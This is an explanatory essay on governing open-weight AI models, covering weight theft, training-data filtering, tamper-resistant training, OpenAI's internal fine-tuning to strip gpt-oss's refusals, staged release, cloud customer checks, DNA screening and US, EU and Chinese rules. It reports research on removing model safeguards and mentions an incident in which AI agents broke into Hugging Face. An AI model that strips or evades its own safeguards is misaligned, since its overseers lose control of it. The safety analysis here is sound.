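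Each host decides how strict these controls are. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned a model with very few refusals and sells access to it alongside mainstream ones. Suspension is also weaker, because a suspended customer can buy access to the same weights from a competing host.

Identity checks at cloud companies also raise a practical problem. Ansari explains that proposals for such checks were designed for large, identifiable customers who rent computers for long training runs, while hosts that answer requests handle far more jobs, which are small and often automated. A cloud company that only rents out the machines may not see the prompts at all.

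NTIA expected large or heavily used models to depend more on commercial data centres, where the authorities at least have a company to approach. But *Guardrails Under Test* calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". A model with 2.8 trillion weights is too big for a home computer, but a business in a permissive country could host a version with its refusals removed and serve it to anyone who opened an account. Its customers would not need the hardware or skill to run the model themselves.

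A download page can ask for a name before releasing a model's weights, but this check happens only once. The person who fills in the form can then copy the file to someone who never saw the page. Stricter checks may not prevent this either. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but the weights had leaked online by March.

Licences also have limited force over downloaded weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, shows that licences with acceptable-use rules are gaining share of downloads from more permissive ones. More users therefore have to accept restrictions, but NTIA had already warned that such terms can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Licences are most likely to influence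 companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and a developer can't sue users it doesn't know about.

Stolen weights could be the most dangerous of the four, because closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones. A thief would get the model without the provider's filters, accounts or logs, and could modify it to stop refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but describes AI data centres as unlikely to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

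A government that steals a model may keep it secret, so ordinary criminals might never get a copy, whereas they could download published weights. But that secrecy also means the developer may not discover the theft. Checking customers more carefully would neither prevent the theft nor reveal it, because the thief does not need to be a customer. The provider has to protect the servers, as well as the staff and suppliers who can reach them.

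### What users gain from their own copy

Defenders are among those who benefit from this lack of outside control. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to analyse the logs of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that its staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. This kept the attack data, including the login credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a vetted local model ready before an incident, according to SC Media.

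Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but security workers are familiar with the difficulty it describes. Vetted access to a hosted model might have solved it, but only if the company had applied in advance, since even a two-day approval is slow when an intruder is inside the network. Even with vetted access, Hugging Face would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company.

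The same privacy matters in more routine work. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can summarise patient records without sharing them with a provider or negotiating the data retention arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. But it has to secure the machines and watch for misuse by its own staff.

Outside researchers need weights for some kinds of study, such as examining a model's internal activity or changing it and observing the effects, because hosted access usually shows them only the model's answers. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier. Some of UK AISI's work also depends on access to weights. Publishing weights therefore helps researchers find flaws, but it makes those flaws harder to fix in copies already in use.

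Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its users. Customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of a decision in Washington. A company in Brazil with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it, whatever the developer or any foreign government decided. This independence is equally valuable to a newspaper that fears its government and a gang that fears the police.

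Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that publishing some models might enable acute misuse, but also that keeping others closed might hinder open science or concentrate power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption, which spreads as easily as any other digital file, and contrasts them with centrifuges, the machines used to enrich uranium.

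The comparison with encryption works well for models that are already public but is less convincing for a new frontier model that exists only on its developer's servers. Few organisations can afford to train such a model, and others can't get its weights unless the developer releases them or somebody leaks or steals them.

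## What can still restrain a downloaded model

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before publishing it. It can choose what the model learns, test what happens when somebody removes the safeguards, and delay or cancel the release. After publication, the remaining restraints lie outside the model. Large models need expensive computers, and the companies that rent them out can check their customers. Many kinds of harm also require something a model can't supply, such as DNA or an unfixed flaw in somebody else's software.

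### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

People can remove a model's refusals because the knowledge behind them is still in the weights. A developer can try to keep the model from learning that knowledge by filtering dangerous material out of its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

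The team wanted the models to lack knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons. It measured their knowledge with expert-written questions on related but harmless biology, such as which modified viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with about 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped or reworked many of the questions.

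The filter first flagged documents that contained enough terms from a technical list, about 8% of the total. The stricter version removed all of them. A second version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep the flagged documents that were probably harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall.

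The team then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

The team itself says that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. Good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless research collection the team used, together with related collections and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Making a dangerous collection would require expertise that a novice lacks but a state-backed team can hire.

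Filtering also withstood fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered-out biology knowledge, but it quickly weakened "circuit breaking", a method applied after training that scrambles how a model processes dangerous subjects. A firm that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore less likely to undo the protection by accident.

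Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with the summary of a biology paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, because a model that never learned virology can still use information about it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model, but a novice may need the model to explain what it means.

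A filtered model can still use information supplied by users. The provider of a hosted model can take advantage of this by filtering the model for everyone and letting only vetted customers connect it to a library of dual-use biology. The developer of an open-weight model can't control what users put in the prompt, so it can't limit such material to vetted customers.

### How far filtering extends

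The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and weaker than comparable public ones, so it matters whether filtering also works on large models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that it worked better as models grew. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, treating medical knowledge as the unwanted subject. For their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching that subject. But Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many weights.

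OpenAI had less encouraging results with a larger model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss-120b and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Its hosted model o4-mini, for which it had not halved that text, did about equally well on biology tests. A model may learn much the same from half the text as from all of it, whereas O'Brien's team tried to remove the subject entirely. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filter probably matter, but add that developers rarely publish enough of them for a proper comparison.

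Filtering the training data is the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. When the study began, it was not known whether the effect of filtering also grows with size in these models.

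Filtering training data works much better against some dangers than others. Facts about a particular virus come from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove. Rude or deceptive language is everywhere, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering for toxic text gave no consistent protection. Filtering would probably do little against fraud, since writing a fraudulent letter takes the same skills as writing a polite business letter.

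Hacking is harder to classify. Moonshot AI says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its successor to K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But it also advertises the model's coding ability, and a good programmer already knows much of what an exploit writer needs. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security skills as an unsolved problem.

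Filtering training data is most effective at hindering novices who want help with biology. A criminal who can already program loses less, and can give the model the documents it lacks. A state-backed team can do the same, or train the model on the missing material.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Other developers try to protect the safeguards themselves through tamper-resistant training, in which they simulate attempts to undo a model's refusals and train the model to withstand them. But in *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five hardened against tampering, and could make every one comply with harmful requests while preserving most of its general ability.

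Inventors of defences against hostile fine-tuning have often reported that their methods survive thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked these methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. Casper and colleagues think any safeguard can be removed with enough data and training, so a defence can only make removal harder.

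Only the first person to remove a hardened safeguard needs the skill to do it. If that person uploads the altered model, novices who might never have managed the removal themselves can download it. The previous section described thousands of altered copies. Tamper resistance is therefore useful against novices only until someone capable breaks it and shares the result, which is unlikely to take long for a popular model.

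### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Users can remove refusals from an open-weight model, so a developer who tests only the version that refuses harmful requests learns little about the danger of releasing the model. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore made its own harmful versions of the model and kept them private.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without harming its other abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking exercises.

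The ordinary gpt-oss model scored zero on one test of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat human experts. The altered model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also compared it with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, High is the level at which OpenAI expects a model to give novices meaningful help with known threats. The altered model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, but worse on the other three and in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model had not reached High in either field.

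OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. It found that other open-weight models scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The altered version generally scored highest, but OpenAI had not given the other models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead.

The first comparison is more useful because it tests whether the model is dangerous. A developer can pass the second just by being slightly less advanced than another developer. If ten developers each add a little to what is available, each can truthfully call its own contribution small even if the total is large. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's approach a moving target, tied to internal rules and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability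 within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

The American company Thinking Machines has since used a similar procedure for Inkling, its own open-weight model. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that Thinking Machines made versions of Inkling that no longer refused requests, and that these gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. The company accepts that matching existing models isn't enough on its own, because a model that is easier to use or adapt could give more people the same ability.

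Such a test restrains users only if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result. Keeping the weights private hinders all three kinds of user, except a state that can steal them. OpenAI's decision was also fairly easy because gpt-oss was well behind the company's best models. A developer whose open-weight model was close to the frontier in 2026 would face a harder decision, since OpenAI now rates some of its own models High or Critical for cybersecurity.

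### Hosting a model before releasing it

A developer can also learn about a model by hosting it for a while before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines proposes giving access in stages:

1. A limited group uses the model through an API, so that defenders can look for weaknesses in their own systems.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and vetted researchers examine its internal workings.
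3. The public uses it under monitoring, so that the developer can see what people try to do with it.
4. The developer publishes the weights if the evidence from the earlier stages supports it.

The order of the stages can vary, and a model may never reach the last one. During the earlier stages, the developer keeps the powers of a provider and can reconsider the release if it sees serious misuse.

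Moonshot has hosted its recent models before releasing their weights, but only briefly. Kimi K3 was available only through the company's own platform from July 16, 2026, until its weights came out eleven days later. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot opened hosted access to the new model on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on November 5.

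Eleven or twelve days is a short time to discover misuse, given that Anthropic needed ten just to investigate the 2025 espionage campaign after noticing it. When Moonshot launched the hosted versions, it also promised to release both sets of weights. A company can break such a promise if it sees something alarming, but the schedule suggests that Moonshot planned these periods more as product launches than as safety trials.

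A staged release delays all users' access to the weights by the length of the hosted period. A patient criminal or state-backed team can simply wait, or use the hosted model harmlessly until the weights are out. The delay mainly benefits defenders who use the time to fix their systems, so it is worth little if they get no early access or can't act on what they find. Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

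### How much memory a model needs

Anyone who has downloaded a model still needs a computer that can hold it. The weights, which developers also call parameters, have to fit in the machine's memory if the model is to run at a useful speed. A developer can store each weight with more or fewer bits. Using fewer makes the model smaller and usually a little less accurate. Eight bits make a byte, so:

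memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with one trillion weights at 4 bits each needs about 500 gigabytes of memory for its weights (1 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes). It also needs working memory, partly to keep track of the conversation, and the amount grows with text length and the number of simultaneous users.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
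|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* test models | 6.9 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB |
| A model with one trillion weights | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

A good home graphics card has between 16 and 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for gpt-oss-20b at 4 bits but not for gpt-oss-120b. The published files for Kimi K3 come to 1.56 terabytes, according to Interconnected, a technology blog. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot has already compressed the model. Holding the files would take twenty data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $25,000 a chip, the price Solaiman and colleagues used in early 2025, the chips alone would cost half a million dollars.

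Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, less than 4% of the total, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This greatly reduces the computing needed for each answer, but it does not reduce the memory needed by as much, because the next token may use different weights.

Few people will buy twenty such chips for occasional use, but many could afford to rent them for an evening. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) cites analysts who believe that most companies would struggle to run K3 themselves. The largest open-weight models therefore often run on rented machines or on the servers of companies that sell access to them, while smaller ones run at home without anyone else's involvement.

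Hardware cost is an obstacle for a novice who wants to run the most capable open-weight model in complete privacy, but it hardly affects a novice who is content with a small one. A skilled criminal can rent machines or steal access to them, and a state-backed team can buy its own. The obstacle also shrinks as developers make smaller models more capable.

### Checking who rents the computers

People who rent computing power deal with a cloud company, which can ask them questions. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require cloud companies to check their customers. The government would set a threshold of computing power that covered only high-risk development of frontier models, and would adjust it as the technology changed. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. The government would need enough expertise to design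 and enforce the rules with the industry. It would also need other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise rent abroad.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

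The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by then. The identity checks rested on a separate executive order from January 2021, but a proposed rule does not oblige any company to carry them out.

Even a final rule of this kind would have done little about downloaded models, because it concerned the training of very large models. Biden's order set the provisional threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 10¹⁹ by the usual rule of thumb, roughly eight million times fewer. Running a finished model also takes little computing. Kimi K3 needs about 200 billion operations per token, so a user could generate some 480 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. A government could lower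 the threshold, but cloud companies would then have to investigate enormous numbers of ordinary businesses.

The identity checks would apply to customers of any size, so they do not have this problem. They would give investigators a name to start from after an attack. But the proposed rule covered only foreign customers, so a criminal in Ohio renting machines in Virginia would not have had to pass the new check.

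A cloud company also sees much less of what its customers do than a model provider does. The model provider receives every prompt in readable form, because its own software has to answer it. The cloud company knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. The prompts stay inside the customer's software, so the cloud company can't easily tell a customer drafting insurance letters from one drafting fraudulent emails.

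The cloud company could in principle inspect what customers run on its machines, but customers choose it partly because it promises not to. A hospital would not rent machines from a company that reads its patient records. Confidential computing can also hide a customer's work from the cloud company, just as it can from a model provider's staff. If the company does not see the content, it has to detect misuse from complaints by victims, requests from the police, and unusual patterns of payment or network traffic.

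Know-your-customer (KYC) checks for rented machines would probably deter some novices, who may not want to give their names and may not know how to avoid it. A criminal can use somebody else's account, as many already do with hosted models. A state-backed team can rent through a front company or not rent at all.

### Licences that require a contract

Some cloud companies run open-weight models themselves and sell access through an API. A model's developer can try to control these hosts through the licence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone copy, change, run and sell the model free of charge, with one main exception. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months.

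The requirement does not apply to firms that use the model only internally, build it into a product without giving customers real control over it, or merely pass requests on to another host. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

Moonshot's purpose seems to be commercial. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3* reported in August 2026 that the company wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three largest American clouds. Those talks were at an early stage, but Willison (2026) found seven smaller companies offering K3 through one online marketplace on the day the weights came out.

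The licence's only condition on how people behave is that they obey the law. It does not list forbidden uses or require hosts to check their customers or watch for misuse. Moonshot could add such duties to the separate agreements and refuse to renew with a careless host. This would restore some of the influence it lost by publishing the weights, at least over large companies that care about their contracts.

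The contracts also give governments a way to intervene. Interconnected explains that when a US company downloads a model and runs it, a court might treat the download as a transfer of information that the government can't easily prohibit, an argument made by Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official. Signing a revenue-sharing deal with a Chinese company, however, is plainly a business transaction. If the US government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts could not lawfully continue such a deal with it.

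In July 2026, a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to build K3, which Moonshot denies, and the Treasury Secretary said that sanctions could follow such copying. Sanctions could remove K3 from the most convenient American services, but they would not delete any copies of the weights or bind hosts in countries that ignored the sanctions.

As a safeguard, the licence also applies to the wrong companies. A host with less than $20 million in revenue needs no agreement, yet a small, obscure host may be the most likely to sell access without asking questions. A criminal service would ignore the terms anyway. Licences of this kind mainly inconvenience novices, who depend on someone else to run a large model for them. They do not stop a criminal who rents machines, and a state-backed team running K3 internally would not even breach the contract requirement.

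### Screening orders for DNA

Some checks work without any control over the model. Suppose someone with no scientific training downloads a model whose refusals have been removed and asks it about making a dangerous virus. The model produces only text. To act on it, they would need biological material, and might try to order DNA from a company that makes it to customers' specifications.

A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist examines it, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also checks the customer, for example by confirming that the laboratory exists, does this kind of research and uses the delivery address. It can then fill the order, ask for an explanation, refuse or contact the authorities. The US health department recommended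 both kinds of check in voluntary guidance in 2010.

Screening DNA orders resembles what a provider does for a hosted model, but the DNA company has better evidence. A question about a virus may come from a student or a novelist, and the provider has to guess. A DNA order specifies the exact molecule the customer intends to obtain. DNA companies also receive far fewer orders than chatbots receive messages, so a person can review the doubtful ones. The screening applies whether the customer got the idea from Claude, an altered copy of Kimi K3 or a textbook.

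Screening works only if the companies do it. A customer whom one company refuses can look for another that doesn't screen, and a company that pays specialists to review orders has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Özcan and colleagues argue for more rigorous screening as AI makes expert knowledge easier to obtain. Comparing orders with known sequences may also miss new dangers, so companies that screen orders have to keep up with AI models that design proteins.

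Screening DNA orders is most effective against a novice, who has to buy the DNA and may be unable to explain the order convincingly. A trained biologist at a respectable laboratory is harder to stop, because both the customer and the purpose look normal. A state-backed team can make DNA in its own laboratories, so it can avoid screening. Screening also does nothing about weapons that need no synthetic DNA, including chemical ones.

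### Fixing the software that attackers target

In cybersecurity, the closest equivalent is to patch the vulnerable software. Once a server's owner has installed the fix for a flaw, an exploit for that flaw no longer works there, whichever model wrote it. Thinking Machines counts early patching among the defences that should be in place before a developer publishes a capable model, and cites Project Glasswing as an example of giving defenders a head start.

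The company is unsure whether open weights will favour attackers or defenders. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, but an attacker needs only the machines that haven't been fixed yet. By VulnCheck's count, few of Anthropic's reported findings have been fixed, which suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slow part. Someone still has to write each fix, and every user has to install it. A hospital, for example, may not be able to restart its equipment whenever an update appears.

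Patching software promptly protects best against novices and ordinary criminals, who tend to rely on publicly known flaws. State-backed teams are more likely to know of flaws that the software's maker has not discovered and so has not fixed.

Fraudsters don't need DNA or a software flaw, and they can write their messages with a small model on a laptop. The most useful check may be banks' existing practice of asking why a customer who has never sent money abroad is suddenly transferring their savings.

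## What governments require of hosts and of those who publish weights

No general federal law in the United States requires AI providers to identify their customers, as banks must, or to watch for misuse. A provider that skips customer checks usually breaks only its own policy, though it must still obey sanctions and export controls and report apparent child abuse material. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to control serious risks but largely lets them decide how. Only China requires providers to verify the identity of ordinary users.

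| Rule | Status | Customer identity | Monitoring | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Binding | No specific check | Developers must track and reduce serious risks | Same duties as for closed models |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Vetted access is one possible safeguard | Signatories monitor after release | Same, except that the duty to secure weights ends on publication |
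| California's SB 53 | Binding | None | Developers report critical incidents | Same duties as for closed models |
| US review programme | Voluntary | None reported | None reported | Exempt |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None | Companies monitor their models, not named customers | No separate rule |
| Chinese rules on public AI services | Binding | Phone number, identity card number or similar | Providers act on illegal use and report it | Duties apply only to whoever offers the model as a public service |

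### The European Union

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A model is included by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties began on August 2, 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could close a developer's download page, but it would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

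Computing power is a crude test of danger. Training takes roughly six operations per token of text for each weight in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold, although DeepSeek's model did about as well on many tests. The Commission can add models below the threshold to the group, but only case by case.

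The Act also has a limited exemption for open-source models. According to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, it spares developers some technical documentation and some of the information they would otherwise have to give companies building on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very large open-weight model has the same safety duties as OpenAI.

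The Act does not tell developers exactly how to meet these duties. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers one way. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can choose whether to sign. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, and notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. If they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, they must show that they comply in some other way.

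Signatories promise to keep assessing a model's risks throughout its life. Under Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, this includes "conducting post-market monitoring after placing the model on the market". The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, changing the model's behaviour, staging access and giving safety tools to other companies that deploy the model, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's summary. Staging access can mean limiting the API to vetted users at first, or holding back the weights. Because these are options, the Code does not require customer checks or forbid publishing the weights.

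A developer that wants to publish weights could comply by doing most of the work beforehand. It could filter the training data, test a version with the refusals removed, and host the model for vetted users and monitor their use. It would have to send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, and publish the weights only if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Afterwards, it could collect reports from users and researchers and look for altered copies on download sites, but it could not see private use. BCLP notes that signatories must report some serious incidents within two days, but a publisher of weights might learn of an incident only from the news.

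Signatories also have to secure their models' weights against theft until they publish them. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces an exception for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The exception is sensible in principle, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. It is harder to apply to a closed model that is worse than the best free one at most tasks but better at virology.

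These rules apply mainly to developers, but customer checks have to be done by someone who deals with users. Ansari compared the EU's threshold with those in President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that all three depend on the computing used for training. None creates a duty based on how much computing people use to run the model. Cooley advises that companies running an open-weight model themselves become responsible for usage monitoring, access controls and safeguards against harmful content.

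### China

China's rules on hosted services are the closest to banking rules. Regulations on AI-generated content, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' identities, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or a company's registration code. Under separate measures on generative AI that followed in August 2023, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn them or restrict their access, keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

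This fills the gap in reporting duties that the Tumbler Ridge case exposed in Canada, but it puts users at serious risk. The 2023 measures also forbid content that threatens state power or national unity, so the authorities can use the same checks to find dissidents as well as fraudsters.

The generative AI measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that uses a model only internally, or a person in Brazil who runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore has to verify its chatbot's users in China, but these measures do not require it to verify people who download its weights abroad.

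### The United States

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of powerful models before their release. The order was separate from the export directive that took Fable 5 offline the same month. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government may get access to certain models in the 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government has no authority to approve or block a launch.

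Officials explained the details to AI companies on August 4. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the programme asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them for testing, and exempts American open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The exemption may be temporary, since officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

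The review is probably less voluntary than it sounds. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later, and OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the framework by September 10. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. Without the text, outsiders can't check what counts as state of the art or what the exemption covers.

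On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees them all. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

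The companies have since agreed to appoint the internal teams and outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could check whether a provider's misuse monitoring works, which would be a gain because outsiders can rarely do so. But the accord does not require the provider to ask customers who they are. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest hosts of other companies' models, are not among the six signatories.

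California's SB 53, a binding state law that took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Both laws make developers more open about their precautions, but neither requires them to identify customers or review what those customers type.

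### From export controls to monitoring

The US government has also considered controlling the weights themselves. In a July 2024 report, NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. One chapter, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, compares restricting weights, monitoring them and promoting openness.

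Restrictions on publishing weights could make biological weapons harder to develop, but they could also slow safety research and drive investment abroad. They would achieve less if other countries kept publishing. A rule for large models would also miss the open-weight image generators with fewer than 10 billion weights that people already use to make sexual images of children. Monitoring costs the government and companies money, but it lets officials focus on the models that prove dangerous.

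The weakness of this advice is that officials may discover a danger only after the weights are public, when they can restrict the next model but not recover the released one. Monitoring works best if it includes tests before release. NTIA wanted information about both open and closed models, but the 2026 review programme collects such evidence only for closed ones.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US export control on model weights. Companies would generally have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted all published weights because the Commerce Department, which wrote it, judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The exemption was also practical, since an export licence requirement has little effect on a file that anyone abroad can download.

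The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. The department reasoned that a hostile buyer would not divert a closed model when a better one was free. As in the EU's Code, each release of a more capable open-weight model would therefore have removed the protection from more closed models. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

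### Legal tools against Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived discussion in Washington about how to limit the use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, mentions trade restrictions, limits on government purchasing and official security warnings as alternatives to a ban. Interconnected adds the ICTS rule, which lets the Commerce Department block technology transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries.

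| Tool | What it could do | Effect on a copy that an American company already has |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence to send American technology to the developer | None directly |
| ICTS rule | Block a deal between an American host and the developer | Doubtful if the company made no deal |
| Financial sanctions | Forbid Americans to do business with the developer | Probably little, if no money or services change hands |
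| Government purchasing limits | Keep agencies from buying or using the model | Other users can continue |
| Security warnings | Discourage cautious companies | The company decides |

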